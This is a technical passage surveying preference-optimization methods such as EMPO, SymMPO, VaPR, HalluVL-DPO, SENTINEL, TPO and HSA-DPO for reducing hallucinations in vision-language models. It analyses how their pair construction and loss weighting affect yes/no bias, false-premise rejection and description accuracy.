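Image generators can remove an object without leaving a box behind. *V-DPO* (2024) uses one to repaint important parts of the picture. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces EMPO, which edits the image, the question and the answer. GPT-4o mini lists the entities in the text, a detector locates them, and Stable Diffusion 2 deletes 30% of them or replaces them with others. The replacements are things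 that often appear in such scenes, so that the rejected image goes against what the model would guess from context. CLIP then compares each edited region with the names of the old and new objects. More than 90% of the regions passed at a similarity threshold of 0.5.

For the question, GPT-4o mini rewrites the entities and their attributes so that the wording stays similar but the meaning changes. A third loss of the same form compares the chosen answer under the original question and the rewritten one:

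$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{question}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_w,m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x_w,m)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_l,m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x_l,m)}\right)$$

EMPO also gives tokens that name an entity a weight of 0.7 and all other tokens 0.3. Wu and colleagues removed one part at a time after training LLaVA-1.5 7B on RLAIF-V's data:

| Training | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination |
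|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.1% | 36.6% |
| EMPO | 7.2% | 25.6% |
| Without image pairs | 10.8% | 34.4% |
| Without question pairs | 8.5% | 30.9% |
| Without answer pairs | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| Without token weights | 7.5% | 28.1% |

The row without answer pairs is the most informative, because that model never trained on a rejected answer yet hallucinated less than the one trained with ordinary DPO. On MMHal-Bench, removing the image pairs worsened results the most. Results on general benchmarks were mixed. Scores rose from 60.6 to 69.3 on LLaVA-Bench and from 297.5 to 302.8 on MME's cognition tasks, but fell from 1496.7 to 1389.8 on MME's perception tasks, a slightly smaller drop than with DPO.

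Wu and colleagues also found that deleting or replacing entities worked better than crops, noise or random images. The edits still depend on a list of entities from fixed text, which may have little to do with the model's mistakes. *OViP* (2025) instead generates the rejected images during training. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, the method identifies how a better and a worse answer differ in meaning, and a diffusion model draws a new image from that difference. If the photograph shows a dog but the worse answer describes a cat, the new image can show a cat. The image contrast then follows the current model's errors, but this requires running an image generator alongside training.

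### Does the loss follow from DPO?

Liu and colleagues object that mDPO's image-contrast loss doesn't follow from the derivation of DPO. There, the $\beta\log Z(x,m)$ part of the reward cancels because both answers share an image, but two images have different values of $Z$. Applying the Bradley-Terry model to an image-contrast pair gives

$$\mathcal{L}^{*} = -\log\sigma(u + c), \qquad u = \beta\,[\rho(y_w,m_w) - \rho(y_w,m_l)], \qquad c = \beta\log\frac{Z(x,m_w)}{Z(x,m_l)}$$

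and mDPO in effect sets $c$ to 0.

The algebra is correct, but its consequences are smaller than the objection suggests. The reward and the reference model fix $Z$, so $c$ doesn't change as the model trains. The gradients of the two losses are

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}^{*} = -\sigma(-(u+c))\,\nabla_\theta u, \qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta u$$

Leaving out $c$ changes how much weight each pair gets but not the direction of its gradient. At the start of training, $u$ is 0 and mDPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. Including $c$ would change that weight to 0.12 if $c = 2$ and to 0.88 if $c = -2$.

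There is also a reward for which $c$ really is 0. If the reward is defined as $\beta\,\rho(y,m)$ itself, then

$$Z(x,m) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,m)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,m)} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x,m) = 1$$

for every image. When training compares only answers, this definition costs nothing, because adding the same number to all rewards for one image changes no preference. When it compares images, the definition becomes an assumption: it leaves no room for a sharp photograph to allow better answers in general than a blurred one. Liu and colleagues do not test how much this matters, since they compare mDPO with a different method and not with a corrected version of the same loss. Their own method keeps an anchor that leaves out $\log Z$ in the same way.

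Their second objection is more practical. An image-contrast pair lowers the probability of an answer under the wrong image but never gives the right answer for that image. Their alternative, SymMPO, takes a similar real photograph $m'$, the nearest neighbour by CLIP's image vectors, and produces a correct answer $y'$ for it. The two photographs then provide two ordinary answer pairs, in which each answer is chosen for its own image and rejected for the other:

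$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y,m) - \rho(y',m)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y',m') - \rho(y,m')]\big)$$

Each bracket contains a single image, so $Z$ cancels. The loss also prevents a preference based on the text alone. If the model came to prefer $y$ over $y'$ by a margin of $t$ whatever the image, the two parts would be $-\log\sigma(t)$ and $-\log\sigma(-t)$, whose sum is lowest at $t = 0$. Rearranging the terms shows how close the two methods are:

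$$[\rho(y,m) - \rho(y',m)] + [\rho(y',m') - \rho(y,m')] = [\rho(y,m) - \rho(y,m')] + [\rho(y',m') - \rho(y',m)]$$

The left side adds up the two answer contrasts, and the right side adds up two image contrasts, one for each answer. SymMPO also penalises the squared difference between the two answer margins. A text-only preference of $t$ adds $t$ to one margin and subtracts it from the other, so this penalty also discourages that preference.

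Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on 21,400 images and prompts. Qwen2.5-VL-32B described each image. DeepSeek-V3 then used the description to label the claims in sampled answers as true or false and to write the pairs.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | AMBER accuracy, yes-or-no questions | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.44 | 71.3% | 12.9% |
| mDPO | 2.71 | 80.6% | 19.9% |
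| SymMPO | 2.89 | 82.6% | 19.5% |
| SymMPO without the symmetric loss | 2.53 | 81.7% | 18.1% |

SymMPO is somewhat better than mDPO, but it also uses extra answers, a second anchor and the penalty on unequal margins, so the table doesn't show that a sounder derivation caused the improvement. The last row retains most of the gain over DPO in yes-or-no accuracy, but the symmetric loss matters more on MMHal-Bench.

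### Rejected images that are too easy or still fit

With any rejected image, both log-ratios and the margin start at 0, so an image is too easy only if a crude cue lets the model widen the margin quickly. If the answer describes planes and the rejected image shows a kitchen, the model only has to recognise the kind of scene. The weight of the pair then shrinks before the model has learned to count planes. This would explain why unrelated images did not improve Bunny's descriptions. A black image has a similar weakness, since the model only has to notice that the picture is missing. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, similar photographs, noisy copies and generated images all worked better than black images for both mDPO and SymMPO. SymMPO did worse than mDPO only with black images, because there is no sensible answer $y'$ to write for them.

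The opposite mistake is to choose a rejected image that the answer still fits. A photograph of four planes still shows four planes after a 30-degree rotation, and a crop may remove only sky. Such a pair teaches the model to doubt a true statement because the image is rotated or cropped. Long descriptions nearly always have this problem to some degree. If a mask hides the refrigerator in a kitchen, only one sentence of the description may lose its support, but the training loss lowers the probability of the whole description given the masked image. EMPO reduces this effect by giving more weight to entity tokens. In LPOI's series, an outfit that is three-quarters visible is still blue, but the ranking means only that the full image supports the answer better.

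LPOI's check with Idefics2 is meant to catch images that still fit, and takes about five hours for 10,000 examples. Leaving it out made little difference, with Idefics2 hallucinating in 6.0% of Object HalBench descriptions instead of 5.3%. The check can also discard useful pairs. If a mask hides the sink in a bathroom and Idefics2 still accepts "There is a sink", LPOI moves on to another object, even though the training should correct this very error.

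Whether an altered image still matches the answer also depends on what the answer claims. Cropping, masking and deletion can remove the support for "There is a dog on the sofa", but they can't make "There is no dog in the image" false. For that answer, the rejected image has to contain a dog, which can be done by editing one in, generating a new image or using another photograph.

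## Pairs for yes-or-no and other short questions

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so nobody needs to invent a plausible error, as they would for a description. If the correct answer to "Is there a chair in the image?" is "no", the rejected answer has to say "yes". However, every pair contains the same two words, so a model can learn to prefer one of them without using the image.

### What a surplus of "yes" teaches

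When the two answers in a pair are the single words "yes" and "no", both follow the same image and question, so the margin depends only on the difference between their raw scores. If training raises the score of "yes" relative to "no" by the same amount $b$ for every image and question, the margin is $\beta b$ for pairs where "yes" is the chosen answer and $-\beta b$ for pairs where "no" is.

Now take ten questions about ten photographs, with "yes" as the right answer to eight of them. The average loss is

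$$\mathcal{L}(b) = -0.8\,\log\sigma(\beta b) - 0.2\,\log\sigma(-\beta b)$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta b) = 0.8$, or $\beta b = \log 4$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the shift $b$ is 13.9. The table compares this dataset with one that has five questions of each kind.

| Shift $b$ towards "yes" | Odds of "yes" multiply by | Loss, 8 "yes" and 2 "no" | Loss, 5 "yes" and 5 "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
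| 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.574 | 0.724 |
| 13.9 | about 1 million | 0.500 | 0.916 |
| 20 | about 485 million | 0.527 | 1.127 |

In the unbalanced dataset, a general preference for "yes" lowers the loss by more than a quarter and gives a reward accuracy of 80%, even though the model has learned nothing about the images. Training rarely reaches the minimum, but the surplus of pairs with "yes" as the chosen answer shifts the model toward "yes" from the first step. In the balanced dataset, any general shift toward "yes" or "no" raises the loss.

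Even when "yes" and "no" are balanced overall, they can be unbalanced for particular objects. Suppose "yes" is right for four of five questions about chairs and one of five about clocks. The model can then learn to make "yes" more likely for chairs and less likely for clocks, and the loss again falls to 0.500 without using the images. A stricter remedy is to ask the same question about two images with opposite answers, as NaturalBench does.

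Balancing the pairs also doesn't remove a bias that the model already has. Supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers corrects such a bias directly. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for every question, its average loss on five "yes" and five "no" answers is 1.204, which falls to 0.693 if the probability moves to 0.5. The DPO loss depends only on how the model has changed from the reference model, so it starts at 0.693 however biased the reference model is. With balanced pairs, shifting every answer equally towards "no" raises this loss, so the model has to correct the bias by learning which answer is right for each image.

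### Full sentences instead of single words

Most yes-or-no questions in LLaVA's supervised fine-tuning data have the answer "yes", so Wadhawan and colleagues sampled equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers for VaPR. This also balances the rejected answers, since each is the opposite of the chosen one. For existence questions, they prompted GPT-4o to reverse the "yes" or "no" and to rewrite both answers so that each gives the "yes" or "no" and then restates the question.

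One published question asks whether a traffic light shows that it is ok to walk. The table gives three ways to write the pair, and the last is an invented example.

| Form | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | Yes | No |
| VaPR | Yes, the light indicates it's safe to walk. | No, the light says it's not safe to walk. |
| With visual evidence | Yes, the light shows a walking figure. | No, the light shows a raised hand. |

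One changed word adds little to the margin, as in the example with "four" and "six", so a single-word pair keeps a high weight long after the model has learned the answer. Training keeps pushing "yes" and "no" apart, which makes any imbalance in the data more harmful. In a sentence pair, later words can also add to the margin, so the weight may fall sooner.

But the later words in VaPR's version carry little information about the image. Once the model has written "No", a phrase such as "it's not safe to walk" follows almost automatically. Replacing "indicates" with "says" changes only the wording.

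The version with evidence names something visible, so the pair also trains the model on what the light looks like. But the model still writes the verdict before the evidence. Reversing the order, as in "The light shows a walking figure, so yes", would let the evidence influence the verdict. Both answers would then begin "The light shows a" and first differ in what they say about the image.

Wadhawan and colleagues used full-sentence answers because they considered them better suited to preference optimization, but they didn't test them against single-word answers. They didn't ask for visual evidence in their existence prompt.

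### Colours, counts and positions

Other short questions have many wrong answers, so the editor has to choose one. VaPR's prompts set different limits on that choice:

| Question | What GPT-4o changes | Content of a published pair |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The verdict | The man would not score a touchdown → he would |
| Colour | Every colour in the answer | Orange, blue and silver train → pink, turquoise and white |
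| Counting | Every count in the answer | Three bears, two of them cubs → seven bears, six of them cubs |
| Position | The spatial relation | A cat lying on its back → on its side |

The colour and counting prompts allow only the colour or count to change, apart from edits that grammar requires. The new values must be realistic for the object and must not be on the penalty list of overused substitutes. For counts, the ban covers both words and digits. If GPT-4o uses a banned colour, it gets a second attempt. If that also fails, the question goes back into the pool, and a later run tries it again with a different list.

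The penalty list is a looser version of balancing "yes" and "no". At the start of training, all pairs have the same weight, so the general push on a colour word depends on how often it is chosen minus how often it is rejected. This push cancels only if each colour is chosen as often as it is rejected, which the list doesn't guarantee.

The counting example also shows why the prompt requires every count to change. The false answer is consistent because an adult bear and six cubs make seven. If GPT-4o had changed only the total, the model could have found the error by adding up the numbers in the text. The prompt doesn't specify how much the count should change. In other published pairs, three women become two and three motorcycles become six, and detecting the smaller change probably requires more careful counting.

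The position prompt leaves more freedom in writing the rejected answer. In one photograph, a toilet stands outdoors among grass and trees, and the rejected answer puts it in the corner of a bathroom with white-tiled walls and a sink. This error changes the whole scene, but it's useful because a model would make the same error if it relied on where toilets usually are.

### More "no" on NaturalBench

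Before training on VaPR, the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL models answered "yes" too often on NaturalBench. Training reduced this bias. Wadhawan and colleagues report that the models began to answer "no" more often than "yes", and they attribute the shift to better perception and reasoning. The shift was strongest in LLaVA-1.5 13B.

Better perception could produce part of this shift toward "no". A model that says "yes" too often makes most of its mistakes on questions whose answer is "no", so correcting mistakes changes more answers from "yes" to "no" than from "no" to "yes". But each yes-or-no question in NaturalBench has the answer "yes" for one image and "no" for the other, so a perfect model would give each answer half the time. The models now answer "no" more than half the time, so they are biased toward "no". VaPR's balanced existence pairs don't reward this bias, and its cause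 is unclear.

NaturalBench scores rose for all six models, including from 12.7 to 14.5 for LLaVA-1.5 7B, from 14.9 to 18.2 for the 13B version and from 32.0 to 32.8 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The low values suggest that these are group accuracies. Even this strict measure can improve without better perception. Suppose a model's score for "yes" exceeds its score for "no" by 3 when a photograph contains a dog, and by 1 when it doesn't. The model answers "yes" both times. If training lowers both differences by 2, they become 1 and −1, so the model answers both correctly, although it separates the two photographs no better than before.

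Questions that aren't yes-or-no test perception better, since a preference for "no" can't help with them. CV-Bench, a test of visual skills, includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. VaPR raised accuracy on these questions from 70.0% to 71.7% for LLaVA-1.5 7B and from 69.7% to 72.7% for the 13B version. On questions about which object is closer to a third one, the 13B model gained 3.9 points and the 7B model lost 2.0. The 13B model therefore probably learned to see somewhat better, in addition to saying "no" more often.

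### A moved threshold on POPE

OPA-DPO fine-tunes a model on corrected answers before DPO. Yang and colleagues tested it on the 3,000 adversarial questions of POPE, which ask about objects that often appear with those in the image. LLaVA-1.5 7B's precision rose from 89.10% to 95.61%, but its accuracy fell from 84.93% to 82.60%.

They don't give recall for this test, but it follows from the other two numbers because half of the correct answers are "yes", as Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, confirm. Let $T$ be the number of correct "yes" answers and $F$ the number of false ones. Then

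$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{T + (1500 - F)}{3000}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{T}{T+F}$$

and solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{(3000 \cdot \text{accuracy} - 1500)\cdot\text{precision}}{2\cdot\text{precision} - 1}$$

| | Before training | After OPA-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "yes" | 1,194 | 1,025 |
| False "yes" | 146 | 47 |
| Correct "no" | 1,354 | 1,453 |
| False "no" | 306 | 475 |
| Recall | 79.6% | 68.3% |
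| Share of "yes" answers | 44.7% | 35.7% |

The trained model gives 99 fewer false "yes" answers but misses 169 more objects that are present. Yang and colleagues call its strategy slightly conservative.

A simple model from signal detection theory can estimate how much of this is a moved threshold. It supposes that each question produces an amount of evidence for "yes", which follows a bell curve for present objects and another bell curve of the same width for absent ones. The model answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, measures how well the model tells present from absent objects:

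$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{recall}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false "yes" rate})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. After training, the false "yes" rate fell from 9.7% to 3.1%, and the distance $d'$ rose from 2.12 to 2.34. If only the threshold had moved, a recall of 68.3% would have come with about 75 false "yes" answers, but the model gave 47. A higher threshold could therefore explain most of the reduction from 146, and the rest suggests a small improvement in perception. That improvement is uncertain, because a moved threshold alone can also change $d'$ if the two curves differ in width.

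The same calculation for other versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B, which Yang and colleagues tested on the same questions, helps locate the cause:

| Training | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.93% | 89.10% | 79.6% | 44.7% |
| POVID | 84.77% | 89.01% | 79.3% | 44.6% |
| HA-DPO | 84.90% | 90.42% | 78.1% | 43.2% |
| RLAIF-V | 81.57% | 94.97% | 66.7% | 35.1% |
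| OPA-DPO, before the DPO stage | 82.53% | 95.36% | 68.4% | 35.9% |
| OPA-DPO | 82.60% | 95.61% | 68.3% | 35.7% |

Nearly all of OPA-DPO's shift is already present after supervised fine-tuning, before the model trains on any preference pairs. RLAIF-V produces a similar shift, and OPA-DPO takes its prompts and reference answers from RLAIF-V's dataset. Something in those answers may make the model more reluctant to say "yes", but the experiment doesn't identify it.

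The untrained model already answered "yes" to fewer than half of these questions, while on NaturalBench it answered "yes" too often. A single test therefore can't establish a yes bias, and training a model to answer "yes" less often can make it worse on questions where it already answers "yes" too rarely.

### Questions with a false premise

A question can also wrongly imply that an object is in the image. If someone asks "What colour is the chair?" about a picture of a room without a chair, answering "brown" would confirm the false premise. The correct answer must say that there is no chair.

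HalluScope, the benchmark by Khayatan and colleagues, compares such questions with direct ones. For each image it selects an object that is present, an unrelated absent object, and an absent object that would fit the scene. To find the last of these, it measures how much more often two objects $a$ and $b$ appear together than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

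It adds up the positive values between each candidate and the objects in the image, then picks the absent candidate with the highest total. In a baseball scene, this is a baseball cap. The direct question is whether the image contains a baseball cap, and the false-premise question is what logo is on the batter's cap.

Some newer models recognise that an object is absent when asked directly but still accept the false premise that it is present. On images with objects from COCO's annotations, Qwen2.5-VL 7B correctly answered 81.5% of the direct questions about expected but absent objects and rejected 64.8% of the false premises. InternVL3.5 8B answered 64.9% correctly and rejected 41.6%.

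Khayatan and colleagues built HalluVL-DPO to correct this. Its training data consists of generated images and questions about them. The model being trained writes most of the answers, guided by hints about whether an object is present. A correct hint produces the chosen answer, and a false hint produces the rejected one. The basic version uses a hint for only one answer in each pair and keeps the pair if that answer differs enough in meaning from the model's original answer.

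If the chosen answer always disputed the question's premise, the model could learn to dispute every premise. The training set of 20,000 pairs therefore includes about 3,300 pairs with false premises and the same number with true ones. In a further 3,300 pairs with true premises, the rejected answer keeps the object but gives it a wrong attribute, such as another colour. The rest are direct existence questions and descriptions.

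The table shows the percentage of correct answers on HalluScope before and after training.

| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Expected absent object | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 94.85 | 89.17 | 58.50 | 5.85 |
| With HalluVL-DPO | 87.35 | 94.03 | 76.50 | 83.54 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 93.32 | 96.57 | 85.33 | 57.96 |
| With HalluVL-DPO | 93.40 | 96.13 | 83.25 | 80.40 |

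LLaVA-1.5 again became more inclined to answer "no" to direct questions, so it denied some objects that were present. Qwen2-VL's answers to direct questions changed little, but it rejected many more false premises.

HalluScope has no questions with true premises, so a model that rejects every premise would get a perfect score in the last column. CP-Bench has 750 questions with true premises and 750 with false ones. There, HalluVL-DPO raised the share of false premises that Qwen2-VL rejected from 19.2% to 63.4%, and the share of true premises that it wrongly rejected from 12.0% to 24.7%. LLaVA-1.5 rejected almost nothing before training, and afterwards it rejected 71.2% of the false premises and 24.5% of the true ones. Both models became much better at distinguishing true premises from false ones, but they now reject about a quarter of the true ones, even though the training data had equal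 numbers of both.

A weighted version of the method gives more influence to pairs in which one answer mentions an object that the other doesn't. It further raised Qwen2-VL's rejection rate for false premises, to 75.0%, but wrong rejections also rose, to 30.4%.

Learning to reject false premises doesn't necessarily improve a model's answers to direct questions. Khayatan and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 on their reconstruction of Antidote, an earlier method with half as many existence questions in its data. With the best settings they found, the model rejected 81.8% of HalluScope's false premises, but its accuracy on direct questions about expected absent objects fell from 58.5% to 53.9%. In their ablation, removing one type of pair mainly hurt results on tests with similar questions, but removing the pairs with wrong attributes lowered results on every benchmark.

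*Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift* (Xu, 2026) includes questions with false premises in a larger set of difficult pairs. The chosen answer rejects or questions the premise, and the rejected answer accepts it and invents details. One question is about a car in a garage where dark structures near the entrance make a car seem plausible. The model, which combines an image encoder with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, is first trained with supervised fine-tuning on basic visual tasks, then with DPO on about 50,000 to 120,000 harder examples.

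On 839 test questions, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer in 32.9% of cases and the earlier model's in 24.7%. Two other judges also preferred the trained model's answers more often. The test covers many kinds of scenes and questions, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the false-premise pairs. Xu also gives examples in which the trained model declines to guess the number of pages in a book or the price of food when the photograph doesn't show it.

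### "I don't know" between right and wrong

A preference pair can't express that declining to answer is better than a wrong answer but worse than a right one. *Mitigating Low-Level Visual Hallucinations Requires Self-Awareness* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each question three ranked answers. The questions are about properties such as blur, noise and lighting. The dataset has about 200,000 examples, including 57,000 yes-or-no questions split evenly between yes and no.

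The method starts with a correct answer and masks part of it. A model then fills the gap without seeing the image to produce the wrong answer. Replacing the masked part with "I don't know" gives the middle answer. The method works only if the model's guess differs from the correct answer, but the guess can be right by chance, especially when there are only two options.

If a developer splits this ranking into ordinary DPO pairs with equal weights, "I don't know" is chosen over the wrong answer and rejected in favor of the right one. At the start of training, the effects of these two pairs on the probability of "I don't know" cancel. The model therefore doesn't learn a general preference for refusing, just as it doesn't learn a general preference for "yes" from balanced pairs.

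But equal weights also do little to teach the model to answer "I don't know" to a yes-or-no question. Let $q$ be the probability that "yes" is right, given what the model can make out in the image. In the pairs that compare "yes" with "I don't know", "yes" is the chosen answer with probability $q$, so training favours "yes" whenever $q$ is above one half. When $q$ is below one half, training favours "no" over "I don't know" for the same reason. Training therefore never favours "I don't know" over both "yes" and "no", even when the image is very blurred.

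A developer can change this by giving double weight to the pairs in which "I don't know" beats a wrong answer. "I don't know" then beats "yes" when $2(1-q) > q$, or $q < 2/3$, and beats "no" when $q > 1/3$, so training favours refusing whenever $q$ lies between one third and two thirds. Questions with more possible answers need the extra weight too, because the ranking includes only one wrong answer per question. If five colours are equally likely to be right and equally likely to be picked as the wrong answer, each is the right answer a fifth of the time and the wrong answer in the ranking another fifth, so every colour ties with "I don't know" under equal weights and loses to it under double weight.

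## Pairs for image description

A model can leave uncertain details out of a description without saying so, and a reader who can't see the image won't notice the omission. A description also makes many claims, so most of a rejected description can be true. For example, LLaVA-1.5 may name ten objects in a photograph and get one wrong. Training should make the false claims less likely without making the true ones less likely too.

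### One false sentence among five

Suppose a photograph shows a woman on a park bench with a dog at her feet, and a model describes it like this:

1. A woman sits on a wooden bench.
2. She is reading a newspaper.
3. A bicycle leans against the bench.
4. Trees line the path behind her.
5. The sky is overcast.

Suppose the third sentence of a rejected description mentions a bicycle that isn't in the photograph. What DPO penalises in this description depends on the chosen answer, which may be a separate description of the photograph, a copy with the third sentence corrected, or just a different third sentence after the same opening.

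| Rejected text | Separate description | Corrected copy | Third sentence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1 and 2 (true) | Less likely | Cancel | Outside the loss |
| Sentence 3 (false) | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| Sentences 4 and 5 (true) | Less likely | Slightly less likely after the bicycle | Not in the pair |

If each sentence has 12 tokens and the chosen answer is a separate description, DPO pushes down the probability of 60 tokens in the rejected description, 48 of them in true sentences. The chosen description may state some of the same facts in other words, which partly offsets this. Over many pairs, a true detail becomes less likely if it occurs more often in rejected descriptions than in chosen ones.

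Pairs that match an error-free description with a faulty one can easily teach the model to write less, because longer descriptions offer more chances for error. Suppose short descriptions name four background objects and long ones name eight, and each object is wrong 10% of the time. About 66% of the short descriptions and 43% of the long ones are then free of errors. When such a pair contains one short and one long description, the short one is the chosen answer in 72% of cases, even though the long descriptions are just as accurate per object.

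A corrected copy, like those that RLHF-V's annotators wrote, avoids most of this. The shared opening cancels in the loss, but sentences 4 and 5 follow different text in the two answers, so training still affects them slightly. A pair that contains only the two versions of the third sentence removes these effects too.

### Sentence pairs with a shared opening

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) present SENTINEL, which builds sentence pairs from ordinary photographs instead of the masked ones used in HII-DPO. They began with captions of 300 COCO images, in which invented objects became more common later in the text. Removing invented objects from the second sentence left fewer in later sentences.

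They first used this finding without any training. LLaVA-1.5 7B generated five candidates for each sentence, and the detector GroundingDINO helped select one without invented objects. The share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination fell from 52.7% to 33.5%, but the extra sampling slowed down every answer. SENTINEL instead does the sampling and object checks when building the training data.

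The model samples several candidates for the next sentence of a detailed description. A parser extracts the objects that each candidate mentions, and two detectors, GroundingDINO and YOLO World, look for them in the image. An object counts as present if both detectors find it and as invented if neither does. The method ignores objects that only one detector finds. A sentence with an invented object can become the rejected answer, and a sentence whose objects are all present can become the chosen one. The method then adds the chosen sentence to the description so far and repeats the procedure until the description ends.

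The loss is ordinary DPO with the opening as part of the prompt. Peng and colleagues built 8,600 pairs for LLaVA-1.5 7B from about 4,000 Visual Genome images. Training lowered the hallucination rate from 52.7% to 4.3% on Object HalBench and from 35.5% to 14.6% on AMBER. The MM-Vet score rose from 31.0 to 32.6.

The method also worked on newer models, each trained on pairs from its own samples. On Object HalBench, the hallucination rate fell from 14.3% to 4.8% for Qwen2-VL 7B and from 15.0% to 4.7% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, while MM-Vet scores barely changed. HII-DPO reduced hallucination further on Qwen2.5-VL 7B but also lowered the MM-Vet score.

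The ablations on LLaVA-1.5 7B changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Object HalBench |
|---|---|
| Full method | 4.3% |
| A single pair per description, at the first invented object | 5.3% |
| Opening written by greedy decoding | 8.6% |
| Opening made of sentences with invented objects | 14.3% |
| Disputed objects count as invented | 8.3% |
| Disputed objects count as present | 10.3% |
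| Whole descriptions instead of sentences | 10.1% |

For the last row, Peng and colleagues trained on an equal number of whole descriptions. They assembled the chosen ones from sentences without invented objects and the rejected ones from sentences with them. The model learned less from these pairs, even though the rejected descriptions contained many errors. Besides the length of the answers, one reason may be that most sentences in the rejected descriptions follow text that is already false. False openings also made the sentence pairs less effective.

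Each sentence pair covers only a small part of a description, and with 2,000 pairs the hallucination rate was still 39.0%. But the pairs take few resources to produce, and other researchers can reuse them. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) uses the released sets for LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen2-VL 2B. The Qwen2-VL 2B set has about 12,000 pairs.

Some methods select even less text. TL-DPO, from *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (2025), ignores everything outside the hallucinated target and cuts off the training text after that target. It also adds noise to the image inside the target's bounding box.

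### Replacing one topic at a time

Topic-level Preference Overwriting (TPO) keeps whole descriptions but makes both cover the same topics. *A Topic-level Self-Correctional Approach to Mitigate Hallucinations in MLLMs* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts with several descriptions by the model being trained. A text-only language model splits them into short statements, such as "The time on the Big Ben is 3:30", and turns each into a question, such as "What time is on the Big Ben?" The vision-language model's answers to these questions provide further candidates.

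The method then groups statements about the same topic. Two statements $r_i$ and $r_j$ belong together if the language model judges that they describe the same topic and if they relate to the same part of the image:

$$\text{Crl}\big(\text{Sim}(r_i),\, \text{Sim}(r_j)\big) > \tau$$

Here $\text{Sim}(r)$ lists the similarity of a statement to each visual token, Crl is the correlation between two such lists, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The visual condition keeps statements about two different dogs apart even if their wording is similar.

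As in RLAIF-V, a labeler model checks each statement with a yes-or-no question. The statement's score is $p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}$. The model being trained then rewrites its original description twice, once with the highest-scoring statement on every topic and once with the lowest-scoring one. The two versions form the pair.

RLAIF-V only ranks whole answers, so a chosen answer keeps any errors it had. TPO can replace an error with a correct statement from another sample. In the park example, if the original description mentioned an animal, the chosen version might describe a brown dog at the woman's feet, while the rejected version describes a black cat. Both versions mention an animal, so the pair doesn't reward omitting it.

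TPO always picks the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates on a topic, even when the candidates are all true or all false. If they are all true, training on the pair penalises a true statement, and if they are all false, the chosen answer contains an error. TPO also can't add a topic that the original description left out.

On Object HalBench, LLaVA-1.5 7B's hallucination rate fell from 53.6% to 4.0% with LLaVA-NeXT 34B as the labeler, and to 5.8% when the model labeled its own statements. He and colleagues also had GPT-4V compare TPO's constructed answers with random samples and with the labeler's top-ranked candidate, and TPO's answers won on both informativeness and trustworthiness. When Peng and colleagues compared methods on LLaVA-1.5 7B, TPO had a low rate of 5.6% on Object HalBench, but it scored 25.7 on MM-Vet, below the untrained model's 31.0.

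*Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) introduces a different method that is also abbreviated TPO. This method trains on RLHF-V's public pairs without using the annotators' detailed labels.

### Weighting errors by severity

At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives the same weight to a description that invents a person as to one that gets a colour slightly wrong. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang et al., 2024) introduced HSA-DPO to give serious errors more weight.

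In one method, GPT-4 and GPT-4V first check a model's answers sentence by sentence and label each error with a type, a reason and a severity. A minor error gets 1 point, a moderate one 2, and a major one, which changes the viewer's understanding of the scene, 3. These labels are used to train a cheaper detector based on the open model InternVL. The detector flags errors in further answers, and LLaVA-1.5 13B rewrites the answers without them. The rewritten answer becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. The method's developers estimate that 16,000 pairs cost $600 this way, compared with $1,600 with GPT-4V and $4,800 with human annotators.

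The loss multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by its average severity $S$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w,m) - S\,\rho(y_l,m)]\big), \qquad S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} h_j$$

Here $T$ is the number of sentences and $h_j$ is the severity of the error in sentence $j$, or 0 if it has none. If the bicycle is a major error, the five-sentence description has $S = 3/5 = 0.6$. The formula penalises this description less than ordinary DPO does, where the factor is 1. Two major errors would give $S = 1.2$ and a stronger penalty.

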